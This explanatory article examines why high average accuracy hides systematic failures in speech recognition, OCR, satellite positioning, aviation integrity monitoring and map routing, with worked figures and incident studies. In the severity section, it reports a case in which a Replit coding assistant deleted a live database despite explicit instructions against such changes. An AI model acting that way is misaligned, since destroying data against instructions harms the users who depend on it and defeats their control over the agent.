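# Reliability gaps in navigation, translation, text recognition and AI assistants: why high average accuracy still leaves systematic failures

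## What an accuracy figure counts and what it leaves out

Navigation apps, machine translation, optical character recognition (OCR, software that turns pictures of text into searchable text) and AI assistants give right answers most of the time, and people tend to describe each with a single accuracy figure. That figure can be correct but of little use for judging the one answer a user needs. Whisper-Large, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, has an overall word error rate of 14%. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got 27% of street names wrong in recordings of people saying where they were in San Francisco.

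A taxi dispatcher needs little more than the street name. In "I'm on Font", the first two words are easy to recognize and don't help the dispatcher, so a system that got the name wrong every time would still get two words out of three right. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 speech models and reported an average error rate of 44% on street names. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company blog post on the same work, gives 39%, so the rate can only safely be stated as about two in five.

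Accuracy here means the share of counted units, such as characters, words, questions or whole trips, that a system gets right. The error rate is the remaining share, except when scoring text. To score a transcript, an evaluator lines it up with a correct version, the reference, and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Dividing that count by the number of characters in the reference gives the character error rate (CER), and the same measure in words is the word error rate (WER). Because extra words count as errors, a WER can exceed 100%, and a WER of 14% does not quite mean that 86% of the words are right.

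NIST, the US standards agency, follows an international standard in defining accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". The value accepted as true is often one person's transcription. In its guidance, NIST also asks that every accuracy figure come with a realistic test set and a description of the method. It permits a breakdown of the result by type of input but does not ask for one.

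Most published figures come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. NIST's AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the trade news site ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance on the broader population of similar questions. Users generally want to know the generalized accuracy but are given the benchmark accuracy.

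### The unit of counting

An OCR program with 99% character accuracy will get 20 characters wrong on a printed page of 2,000 characters. The number of wrong words depends on where those 20 errors fall.

Suppose first that errors are independent, so each character has a 1% chance of being wrong whether or not its neighbours are. A string of *n* characters is then entirely correct with probability *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the character accuracy, here 0.99. That probability is about 95% for a five-letter word and about 90% for a ten-digit phone number.

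| Character accuracy | Wrong characters per 2,000 | Five-letter words right | Ten-digit numbers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 20 | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| 98% | 40 | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| 95% | 100 | 77.4% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 200 | 59.0% | 34.9% |

If a text recognition system reads each digit correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets nearly one in five ten-digit phone numbers wrong. The same calculation applies to any result that needs all its parts to be right. A route of 20 turns, each with a 99% chance of being correct, is right from end to end about 82% of the time.

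Real errors are seldom spread so evenly. A fold in the paper can ruin a whole word and leave the next line untouched. If the 20 wrong characters on the page make up four five-letter words, 396 of the 400 words are right, and word accuracy is 99% instead of 95%. Word accuracy is therefore higher when errors cluster, even if character accuracy stays the same.

Tanner, Muñoz and Ros (2009), in *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness*, give the limits on how many words can be correct in a text of 1,000 five-letter words with 90% character accuracy. The text has 500 wrong characters. If each is in a different word, 500 words are correct. If the errors fill whole words, 900 are correct. If errors occurred independently, about 590 words would be correct. The same 90% figure can therefore mean losing half the words or a tenth of them.

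Tanner and colleagues compared OCR text from the British Library's 19th-century newspapers with the same passages typed out twice by hand. They found that 83.6% of characters and 78% of words were correct, which is close to the maximum word accuracy possible at that character accuracy. If errors were independent, only about 41% of five-letter words would be correct. The result is strong evidence that errors cluster in the same words, because independent errors would leave 78% of words correct only if the average word were shorter than one and a half letters.

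This is good news for someone reading ordinary prose but less good for someone searching the archive, because errors were more common in the words people search for. Accuracy was 68.4% on "significant" words (those left after removing about 150 common ones such as "the" and "he"), 64.1% on groups of digits and 63.4% on significant words with a capital letter, which are mostly names. Tanner and colleagues suggest that such words are longer or missing from the software's dictionary. They wanted an upper limit on accuracy, so they picked the clearest passages on each page and avoided tables and lists. OCR has improved a good deal since 2009, so the levels are out of date, but the gap between the five figures shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the unit counted.

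People who worked with OCR did not always know which unit their accuracy figures were based on. Holley (2009), of the National Library of Australia, reported in *How Good Can It Get?* that most OCR software was said to be 99% accurate, but that this figure depended on clean modern pages or manual correction. The libraries and contractors she consulted agreed that 98–99% was "good", but not on whether that meant characters or words, or applied to a page or an article. Some were quoting the software's own confidence scores as though they measured accuracy. The range her library gave for its own sample, 71% to 98%, was also based on confidence scores.

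### Averages over unequal slices

*Domino* (2022) defines a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute. The attribute might be a language, a typeface or a type of road. A systematic failure is an error that recurs on an identifiable slice rather than at random. In *Domino*'s example, models trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had come to rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert during treatment. The models often missed the condition in patients without a drain, many of whom had presumably not yet been treated.

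Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on each slice. If the slices do not overlap and together cover all the inputs, then

*A* = Σ (*w*₍g₎ × *a*₍g₎)

where *w*₍g₎ is the share of inputs that belong to slice *g* and *a*₍g₎ is the accuracy on that slice. Let 95% of inputs have an accuracy of 99% and the other 5% an accuracy of 40%. The average is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9605, or about 96%. A system with 96% accuracy on every kind of input would get the same score. In the uneven system, though, the small slice produces about three quarters of all the errors, and a person whose requests all fall inside it (because of their dialect, for instance) faces a system that is wrong more often than right.

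By the same formula, a system that scores 96% could fail every time on any group that makes up less than 4% of its inputs. Names in dictated messages are one such group. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) streamed 106 English messages to eleven speech recognition systems, and names made up 183 of the 10,776 words, or 1.7%. Deepgram had the largest gap, writing names correctly 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, and this added about 0.2 points to its word error rate.

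Overall accuracy depends as much on the weight given to each slice as on the accuracy within it, and the weights come from the test set, which may not resemble the inputs in use. If the difficult slice in the worked example grows from 5% of inputs to 30%, overall accuracy drops to about 81% without any change to the system. Mansoor and colleagues found that two systems with nearly equal scores on one kind of speech can differ widely on another. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had WERs of 7.4% and 7.3% on messages read aloud in a quiet room, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered messages. One person read all the messages and only 16 were whispered, so the exact size of that difference is uncertain. The gap was also large on a separate set of recordings from 107 speakers, where the whispered WERs were 25.0% and 2.1%.

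The same problem occurs in supervised learning generally, not just in speech. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes that a model can have a low expected loss over the whole population while performing worse on some part of it. That part can be hard to find. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, point out that developers often have no labels for the relevant groups. Developers also can't compute accuracy for a group they haven't thought to separate.

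People can plan around a systematic failure more easily than a random one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks of several steps on their own. If an agent always fails on the same recognisable tasks, people can keep those tasks for themselves. They cannot do this if it fails equally often but unpredictably, and accuracy does not distinguish the two cases. Developers can also try to fix a systematic failure once they know where it occurs. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Whisper model on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings of street names, and its accuracy for people whose primary language is not only English rose by roughly 60% or more relative to its starting level.

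### Severity and silent errors

An average accuracy figure does not separate how often a system fails from which inputs it fails on, how badly it fails, and whether anyone can tell.

Misspelling a street name by one letter can have very different consequences. Zhou and colleagues note that Google Maps may still find Alemany Boulevard from "Alemony", while "Bont" for "Font" could put the destination somewhere else. They ran one model's transcripts through the map service and measured the driving distance between the intended place and the one it returned. The distance averaged 1.26 miles for people whose only primary language was English and 2.4 miles for those with another primary language. The consequences of errors by AI agents vary even more. Rabanser and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions against such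 changes. A success rate would count that as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted answer.

In 9% of the street-name recordings, the map service found no location at all. A dispatcher would notice that and ask again. Silent errors, wrong outputs that look exactly like right ones, are more troublesome. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents that speak with customers, gives the example of a caller who hears an incorrect confirmation code and has nothing in the conversation to check it against. Omissions can be just as hard to notice. Two of the systems in the dictation test cut off the last three or more words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages, and the text ended early. WER does not distinguish such omissions from scattered slips. Mansoor and colleagues point out that in a message of eleven sentences of about equal length, a slip in every eleventh word and the loss of one complete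 sentence both produce a WER of about 9%.

These questions are about reliability. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure is dangerous, and identified four components. A reliable system behaves the same way when the same task is repeated, withstands changes in conditions, signals when it is likely to be wrong, and limits the harm when it is wrong. Each component has its own measures, some of which require running the same task many times. In *New Paper*, a plain-language post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns how often a system fails, while reliability concerns the nature of the failures.

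### Where an average is enough

The average error rate is the right figure to use if every error does the same small amount of harm, people see each error when it happens, and errors fall evenly across users and inputs. The expected harm is then the number of uses times the error rate times the harm per error, and breaking the average down would add nothing.

Newspaper search can tolerate some recognition errors, because an important name usually appears several times in a story and a search needs only one correct copy. At the 63.4% accuracy that Tanner and colleagues found for capitalised words, a name printed three times has about a 95% chance of being read correctly at least once, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, since a faded page that spoils one copy may spoil all three. Rabanser and colleagues also accept lower reliability from tools whose output somebody reviews,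 such as a coding assistant that suggests a poor variable name. They take seriously the objection that reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough, but reply that high-stakes unsupervised work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. That range is their own judgement, not a result of the experiments.

The usual alternative to an imperfect system is a person, and people make mistakes too, including when they write the reference answers used to score systems. *Attention-based Extraction of Structured Information from Street View Imagery* (2017) reports that the human-made answer was at fault in 48 of 100 randomly chosen "wrong" readings of French street signs. In the dictation study, the reader departed from the script in 4.2% of words. When Mansoor and colleagues scored the transcripts against what the reader had actually said, the WER of Google's Gemini on quiet speech fell from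 6.9% to 3.7%, so close to half of its apparent error came from the speaker. Double-keying is meant to expose mistakes by having two people type the same text and comparing the results, but when Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken (2013) set out to measure its accuracy, they knew of no earlier research on it.

People and machines may make different kinds of errors, and comparing their error counts doesn't show this. *Pisets* (2026) compares the Russian speech recognition system it describes with people who took the same dictation. The system made fewer spelling and punctuation mistakes than most of them, but it also left out some words and misheard others, in one place writing "skulls" where the text had "ink".

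## How satellite positioning fails and how aircraft are warned

A navigation app finds the phone's position, mainly from satellites, and then plans a route on a stored map. The US Global Positioning System (GPS) is one of four global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), along with Russia's GLONASS, China's BeiDou and Europe's Galileo. Under open sky a phone's position is usually accurate to within a few metres, but between tall buildings it can be on the wrong side of the road or in the next street, and the dot on the map may look no different. Aircraft use the same signals, but their receivers also check whether the position is safe to use and warn the crew if it is not.

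### From travel times to a position

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time the signal was sent. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so the signal takes roughly 0.07 seconds to arrive. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 300 m.

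One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Three spheres meet at two points, one of them usually far out in space, so three satellites would be enough for a receiver with a perfect clock. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but a phone has a cheap quartz one, and its error changes every measured distance by the same amount. The receiver therefore treats the clock error as a fourth unknown and needs a fourth satellite. The measured distance to satellite *i* is

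*ρ*ᵢ = √((*x* − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y* − *y*ᵢ)² + (*z* − *z*ᵢ)²) + *c* × *b* + *e*ᵢ

where (*x*, *y*, *z*) is the receiver's position, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) the satellite's, *c* the speed of light, *b* the receiver's clock error, and *e*ᵢ anything else that has made the distance look longer or shorter. The software starts from a rough guess, calculates what the distances would be from there, and adjusts the four unknowns until the calculated and measured distances agree as closely as possible. Four satellites can give an exact fit even if a measurement is badly wrong. With more than four, no position normally fits them all, and the software takes the best compromise.

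The distance errors then carry over into the position, multiplied by a factor that depends on how the satellites are spread across the sky. A pre-2000 table published by the National Academies uses a typical factor of 2.0 for horizontal position. The factor grows when buildings hide part of the sky and leave only satellites that are close together.

### Reflections between tall buildings

Suppose a pedestrian is on the east pavement of a street that runs north to south. The building beside her blocks the direct signal from a satellite in the east, but the signal still reaches her phone by bouncing off the façade across the street, 15 m away. If the satellite is due east and 45° above the horizon, the detour adds 2 × 15 × cos 45°, or about 21 m. The phone treats the signal as direct, so the satellite seems 21 m too far away and the computed position shifts west, across the street.

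If all the signals reflected off that façade, the computed position would be the pedestrian's mirror image in it, 30 m to the west and behind the opposite wall. In practice the phone also receives some direct signals, but these come mostly from satellites overhead or along the street, which do little to show which side of the street she is on.

van Diggelen and Wang (2020), in *Improving urban GPS accuracy for your app*, describe the same problem from Google's side. In big cities, most or all of the signals may reach a phone only by reflection. The usual result is a position on the wrong side of the street, and in areas with many skyscrapers it can be the wrong block.

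These errors recur in the same places because the buildings don't move and the satellites repeat their paths. A street is therefore a slice with its own error rate, in the sense used for other systems. Each GPS satellite returns to nearly the same point in the sky about four minutes earlier each day, so a phone on a given corner receives similar reflections at about the same time each day. Standing still and averaging more readings helps little while the reflections stay the same.

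### What the official figures measure

Official GPS figures mostly describe the accuracy of the satellite signal rather than that of a phone. According to *GPS Accuracy*, a US government page, the government commits to a global average error of no more than 2.0 m in the distance to a satellite, with 95% probability. On 20 April 2021, this error was at most 0.643 m 95% of the time. An older edition of the page cites position data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. In the first three months of 2011, 95% of horizontal errors were 2.199 m or less, and the most common error was just under 1 m.

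For smartphones, the current page gives an accuracy of 4.9 m under open sky, and worse near buildings, bridges and trees. It does not state what share of positions fall within that distance. If errors follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction, the radius that contains 95% of positions is about 2.1 times the median error. One position in twenty would then be more than 10 m out if 4.9 m is the median error, or more than about 8 m out if 4.9 m is the radius that contains 68% of positions. If it is the 95% radius, the median error would be only 2.4 m. Esri, a mapping software company, found about 90% of phone and tablet positions within 3 m of its baseline in open sky, but this was the company's own test and it is undated.

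Positioning can be consistently poor on some streets even when the 95th-percentile error is small. If the error is 40 m on a few streets that supply 4% of all positions and 3 m everywhere else, the median and the 95th percentile are both 3 m. A person who lives on one of those streets still has a 40 m error every time she calls a taxi from her door.

### What has improved

The satellite signal itself has become more accurate, but this does not shorten the 21 m detour in the street. Another archived edition of *GPS Accuracy* shows the signal's range error falling from 1.6 m in 2001 to 0.8 m in 2013.

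Receivers that use two frequencies can correct for delays caused by the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere. The delay depends on the signal's frequency, so the receiver can compare the two signals, work out the delay and subtract it. In the National Academies table, the ionosphere added 7.0 m of range error for single-frequency civilian receivers and 0.01 m for two-frequency military ones. Leaving aside the deliberate degradation of civilian signals, which ended in 2000, removing the ionospheric error would have cut the combined range error from about 8 m to 4 m. The newer civilian frequency, L5, also makes it easier to separate a direct signal from its reflection when both arrive, but it can't recover a direct signal that a building has blocked.

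Google corrects for reflections by using 3D models of the buildings in more than 3,850 cities to work out which signals are likely to have bounced. This is circular, because identifying the buildings around the phone requires knowing its position. A common solution is to try many candidate positions and keep those whose predicted signals best match the ones received. Van Diggelen and Wang report that the first version of the correction reduced wrong-side-of-street cases by about 50% and the second by about 75%. These are Google's own figures from 2020 and apply only to pedestrians. Google did not say how common these cases were before the correction, so the figures don't show how common they still are.

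Phones can also compare nearby Wi-Fi networks with a database of their locations, and some apps match the camera's view to street imagery. Neither method needs a clear line of sight to a satellite, but both depend on a recent survey of the street.

### Integrity: when the receiver warns its user

Aviation sets four requirements for a navigation system. Accuracy is the size of the error in normal operation, usually given as the limit that 95% of errors fall within. Integrity is the ability to warn the crew in time when they should not rely on the position. Continuity is the probability that a service working at the start of an operation, such as a runway approach, will keep working until the end. Availability is the share of time during which the system meets the other three requirements.

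For a non-precision approach, in which the navigation system guides the aircraft sideways but not downwards, the international accuracy standard requires only that the position error be within 220 m 95% of the time. A phone in an open field is far more accurate than that. The integrity requirement is much stricter. If the error exceeds 556 m, a warning must follow within ten seconds, and this may fail no more than about once in ten million flight hours.

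Many aircraft receivers detect faulty satellite measurements with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which uses spare satellites to check the others. With only four satellites, the receiver can't detect an error, because a wrong measurement produces a wrong position that still fits all four measurements. With five or more, it computes the best-fitting position and compares each measured distance with the distance from that position to the satellite. It squares the differences, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold set high enough that ordinary noise rarely exceeds it. If the total is above the threshold, the measurements are inconsistent and the receiver alerts the crew. With six or more satellites, it can often identify the faulty one and continue without it.

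Noise can keep the test from detecting a moderate fault, so the receiver also computes a protection level. This is the radius within which the true position should lie, with the required probability, even if one satellite has an undetected fault. The receiver compares this radius with the alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate, which is 556 m for the approach above. With a protection level of 300 m, the crew can fly the approach. If a satellite drops out of view and the protection level grows to 700 m, the receiver warns them, although the displayed position may still be accurate to within a few metres.

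A consumer map shows much less. Google Maps draws a blue dot, often with a pale circle around it. Android defines the accuracy radius it gives apps at 68% confidence, so even a correctly sized circle leaves out the true position about one time in three. There is no alert limit, and directions continue from the dot whether the next decision needs 5 m accuracy or 500 m. RAIM would not transfer easily to a city street either, because it works best when only one satellite is faulty, and buildings can degrade most of the signals at once. *GPS Accuracy* notes that in many cases the receiver is working but the map is wrong, which no check on the satellites can detect.

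A warning can also fail because nobody notices it. *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, by Johnson, Shea and Holloway, describes the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995. After the ship's antenna failed, the GPS unit switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. It was designed to sound a warning for about a second and show the letters "DR" on its display. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. Wind and sea carried the ship 17 miles from its displayed position. As a safeguard, the officers also plotted the ship's position by hand on a chart, but they took the positions from the GPS unit.

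### Jamming and spoofing

Deliberate interference is a harder problem for RAIM, which engineers designed to catch faulty satellites. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits that make the receiver report a false position. If the counterfeits agree with one another, they pass RAIM's consistency test. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk because crews usually notice jamming at once, while a false position sometimes appears without any cockpit warning.

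Both are easy because the satellite signals are so weak when they arrive. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from the UN's aviation body, includes measurements from six countries around the Baltic, where the interference was at least ten times as powerful as the strongest satellite signal. The countries traced it to Russian territory and counted 23,438 affected flights in January 2025 and 41,282 in April. The Latvian Civil Aviation Agency reports that ICAO's Assembly later concluded that Russia had violated the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation.

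The counts rely on radio broadcasts in which aircraft report the integrity of their own position, so a flight can count as affected without having been in danger. Spoofing counts are much lower where the paper gives them separately. Between November 2024 and February 2025, 293 flights near Rostov reported false positions that traced a circle around the city. Other official counts come from crew reports. Polskie Radio gives the counts for Sweden, and *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) gives those for Finland.

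| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flights affected around the Baltic (ICAO) | 7.5%, May 2024 | 27.4%, April 2025 |
| GPS losses per 1,000 flights in airline data (IATA) | 39.9, 2023 | 57.1, 2025 (provisional) |
| Reports in Sweden (Polskie Radio) | 55, 2023 | 733, January–August 2025 |
| Reports in Finland (Hunt) | 1,704, all of 2025 | 421, January–February 2026 |

The IATA rate counts losses, and one flight can have several, so it doesn't mean that 5.7% of flights lost GPS. Nearly all of the rise had happened by 2024, when the rate was 56.1. From 2023 to 2025, reported jamming rose 67% and reported spoofing rose 193%, while the loss rate rose 43% (IATA, 2026). Some of that gap may reflect crews reporting more often. Reports can also undercount disruptions. During a disruption over the Netherlands in November 2026, a tracking site counted about fifty affected aircraft, while seven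 bound for Schiphol reported trouble, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026).

Figures for ships are less certain. *Nearly 1,000 ships' GPS jammed near Iran daily, Navy group says* (The Spokesman-Review) reports that a French naval liaison centre counted an average of 970 ships a day with jammed signals near Iran after 13 June 2025. In *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (The National, 2026), a witness at a UK parliamentary hearing gives the same number for the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, but he probably meant the 2025 count. That count almost certainly covered a wider area than the strait, since 50 to 73 larger cargo ships a day pass through the strait in each direction, according to *GPS Jamming in Strait of Hormuz Raises Maritime Safety Concerns* (Schuler, 2025).

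Private trackers disagree about how many ships were affected in 2026. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites one company that counted more than 1,100 on 28 February alone and another that counted 655 from that day to 3 March.

Aircraft can usually cope because they also carry inertial sensors, which track motion without outside signals, and can use radio beacons on the ground. The seven flights to Schiphol landed safely. IATA's overall accident rate for 2025 was 1.32 per million flights, lower than in 2024 and close to the five-year average. The clearest case of harm is the Azerbaijan Airlines flight that crashed on 25 December 2024, killing at least 38 people. Russia's president later said that Russian air-defence missiles were responsible, but two navigation specialists told Hunt that interference had earlier kept the crew from landing at their destination.

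Interference can affect a receiver after the aircraft leaves the jammed area. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Authorities have responded mainly with procedures. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* lists signs that crews should look for, such as a clock that jumps or two sources that give different positions. It also includes the advice to check against instruments that do not use satellites. In July 2026 the European regulator, EASA (2026), added standard wording for pilots and controllers.

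False alarms may be harder to deal with. A spoofed position can trigger a ground-proximity warning to "pull up" when the aircraft is at a safe altitude. The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that colleagues now hear such warnings regularly and that he feared they would stop trusting the alarms. Another pilot said crews sometimes switch the terrain alarm off, which also removes its warnings about real mountains.

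## Map data, road closures and route choice

Once an app has a position, it matches that position to a road on its stored map and works out a route to the destination. Mistakes can occur at this stage even when the position is accurate. If a bridge is missing but still on the map, the app can direct a driver across it even after locating the car to within a metre.

### The road network as a graph

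Navigation software stores the road network as a graph, in which points represent junctions and lines represent the stretches of road between them. Each stretch has attributes such as its length, type, speed limit, surface, width, headroom and permitted direction. A road can be in the right place on the map while most of its attributes are blank or out of date. Fortune (2024) reports that in the winter of 2023–24, cars and delivery vans got stuck on a flight of steps at Greenside Lane in Edinburgh because updates had not reached Apple Maps or Google Maps.

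The app combines this fairly stable map with information that changes by the minute. Phones send in their speeds anonymously, and a cluster of slow phones on a road normally means a traffic jam, but not always. In February 2020 a German artist used 99 phones to make Google Maps show a false jam (deCourville, 2026, *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*).

Reports of closures and other incidents on Google Maps come from several sources. A Google spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country were closed* said the company gets its map and traffic data from "third-party providers, public sources, and user input". A user's report of a crash or an obstacle should disappear unless other drivers confirm it. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a fault in October 2026 that left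 such reports on the map for hours or days in Chicago and elsewhere in the US Midwest.

### Finding the cheapest route

To choose a route, the software gives every stretch of road a weight, usually its predicted travel time, and looks for the path with the lowest total. The textbook method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outwards from the start, always extending the path with the lowest total so far, and stops when that path ends at the destination. As long as no weight is negative, no other path has a lower total. If a weight is wrong, though, the chosen route may not be the best one on the actual roads.

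A driver going from A to D in winter has two possible routes. The main road runs 15 km to B and another 30 km to D, which takes 30 minutes at 90 km/h. The other route follows a smaller road for 8 km to C, which takes 8 minutes at 60 km/h, then an unpaved track over a hill for 12 km to D. Nobody has recorded the track's surface, so the software applies its default speed for minor roads, 60 km/h. It therefore estimates 12 minutes for the track and 20 minutes for the whole route through C.

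| What the map records about C–D | Cost of C–D | Total through C | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and road type only | 12 min | 20 min | Through C |
| Unpaved, so 20 km/h | 36 min | 44 min | Main road, 30 min |
| Impassable in winter | No path | No path | Main road, 30 min |
| Bridge missing | No path | No path | Main road, 30 min |

A single blank surface attribute is enough to send the driver over the hill. Setting the navigation to the shortest route would also do this, even if the surface were recorded correctly, because the route through C is 20 km long and the main road is 45 km.

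Searching for the fastest route also makes such errors more common on chosen routes than on the map as a whole. If a record makes a road look slower than it is, the app avoids the road and drivers lose a few minutes at most. If a record makes a road look faster, the app sends drivers there. Suppose the software compares 20 possible routes, each with a 1% chance of containing a road whose travel time is badly underestimated, and a route with such a road always appears fastest. If the errors are independent, about 18% of searches return a faulty route, compared with 1% of the candidates. Real alternatives share many of their roads, which lowers the 18% figure but still leaves it above 1%.

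Default speeds also cause problems for walkers. Crowe (2026), in *You Probably Shouldn't Use Google Maps for Hiking*, cites a case from *The Narwhal* in which hikers in British Columbia had to be rescued. Google Maps had estimated 5 hours 13 minutes for a mountain trip that can take 8 to 14 hours. Crowe explains that Google's estimates assume walking in towns, which in his experience is two to three times as fast as mountain hiking.

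### Predicting travel time

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She et al., 2021) describes how Google predicts the estimated time of arrival (ETA). The model takes a route that another system has proposed and predicts how long the drive will take.

The model works on road segments that average 50 to 100 m, joined into "supersegments" of about 20 segments that follow common traffic routes. For each segment, it receives the speeds of the past half hour or so, the usual speeds at that time of the week, the segment's length and its road class. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each segment's data with those of its neighbours, then predicts the travel time for the whole supersegment. It does this for cars entering now and 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes from now.

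A longer route needs several of these predictions in sequence. If the first supersegment takes 8 minutes, the car will reach the second one 8 minutes from now, so the system interpolates between the second supersegment's predicted travel times for now and for 10 minutes ahead. If those are 5 and 7 minutes, the estimate is 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6 minutes, which brings the estimated total for both supersegments to 14.6 minutes.

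Google's main measure is the "negative ETA outcome", a trip whose actual duration differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. In Sydney, the new model produced over 40% fewer of these outcomes than the previous system. The paper gives neither the threshold nor the earlier rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% of trips to below 6%, or from 1% to below 0.6%.

The other measure is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. For trips in New York during one week of January 2021, it was 119 seconds for the full model, 130 seconds for a method that added up current speeds and 155 seconds for one that used historical speeds. In Tokyo, the figures were 182, 212 and 250 seconds. Little of the improvement came from the graph, since a simpler neural network that ignored how the segments connect had an error within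 about a second of the full model's in all four cities tested. Both neural networks also had backup models for roads with missing data, which the two speed-based methods lacked, so the comparison somewhat favours the networks.

These figures don't measure whether a road is passable. Every training example comes from a vehicle that reached the end of the supersegment. A car that turns back at a flooded crossing, or gets stuck in it, has no completed travel time, so it adds nothing to the measured error. The model in effect estimates how long the road takes if the driver gets through. If 99 of 100 cars cross a track in exactly ten minutes and the other sinks in mud, a prediction of ten minutes has zero measured error.

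Navigation services also have the least evidence about the roads where it would help most. In 2021, Google had about a million supersegments, covering most motorways, main roads and popular short cuts, and it used simpler models for quieter streets. When few phones appear on a mountain track, the track may be impassable or drivers may have no reason to use it.

### What news reports show about serious incidents

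No official database records accidents in which navigation played a part. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, checked this with police departments and US road safety agencies, then used newspaper reports instead. Public health researchers also use news reports to study rare events that official statistics don't separate out, such as collisions between wheelchairs and cars.

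They searched the news database LexisNexis for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. Two researchers read all of them and removed opinion pieces and duplicate accounts, leaving reports of 158 separate incidents. Two coders with degrees in both geography and computer science then classified each incident by severity, type, road surface, weather, technological cause and other properties. Both coded the same 40 articles to check that they applied the categories consistently. Their agreement on technological cause had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

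The reports describe 52 deaths. Crashes made up 90 of the 158 incidents, and 51 of the crashes involved only one vehicle, which often hit a low bridge or a wall beside a narrow road. Another 31 incidents left people stranded or stuck, and 25 were long detours. In one detour, skiers bound for the Alpine resort of La Plagne arrived in Plagne, 715 km away.

The coders could identify a technological cause in about 120 incidents.

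| Technological cause | Incidents | Share of those with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong road attributes, in total | 64 | 53% |
| of which physical characteristics, such as surface or width | 30 | 25% |
| of which headroom | 17 | 14% |
| of which other attributes, such as traffic rules or ferry crossings | 17 | 14% |
| Unclear directions or display | 18 | 15% |
| Unsuitable or unexplained route preference | 18 | 15% |
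| Wrong place with a similar name | 8 | 7% |
| Address at the wrong coordinates | 7 | 6% |
| Missing or wrong map features | 5 | 4% |

Lin and colleagues state that missing road characteristics contributed to over 24% of incidents, but that percentage excludes reports with no identifiable cause. The 30 incidents linked to missing road characteristics make up 19% of all 158, and the true share could be as high as 43% if all the excluded incidents had the same cause.

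Missing roads were a minor cause compared with missing information about roads already on the map. Lin and colleagues suspect that map companies add roads faster than they collect the attributes needed for safe routing. They recommend excluding a road from route planning until its surface and headroom are known, and accounting for the vehicle and the weather. Trucks were especially prone to attribute problems. Google warns that its directions are not meant for oversized vehicles, according to Kurir's *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*, but this general warning does not identify the bridges that are too low for a truck.

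Errors in satellite positioning did not appear as a cause in any of the reports, but they may have contributed indirectly. In three incidents a driver turned onto a railway line beside a road, and Lin and colleagues think the device probably "snapped" the car's position to the road, so the display looked right. Route preferences did more obvious harm. A Canadian couple in Nevada chose the "shortest" option and followed a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

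These numbers cannot give a rate per trip, because nobody knows how many such incidents went unreported and the study has no count of journeys made with navigation devices. The study therefore can't show whether the devices make driving more or less dangerous overall. Lin and colleagues accept that the devices have probably saved many lives by preventing people from getting lost or guiding them to help.

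The proportions are uncertain too. Newspapers prefer to report deaths and strange events, which may inflate the share of fatal incidents. But when a driver dies alone, often nobody learns what directions the device was giving, so some fatal incidents may be missed. The search covered only English-language articles, so 97% came from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Drivers from outside the area accounted for 78% of the incidents in which the coders could tell whether the driver was local, but people also rely on navigation more when they are away from home. The breakdown is best read as a list of ways navigation fails, with attribute problems clearly among the most common.

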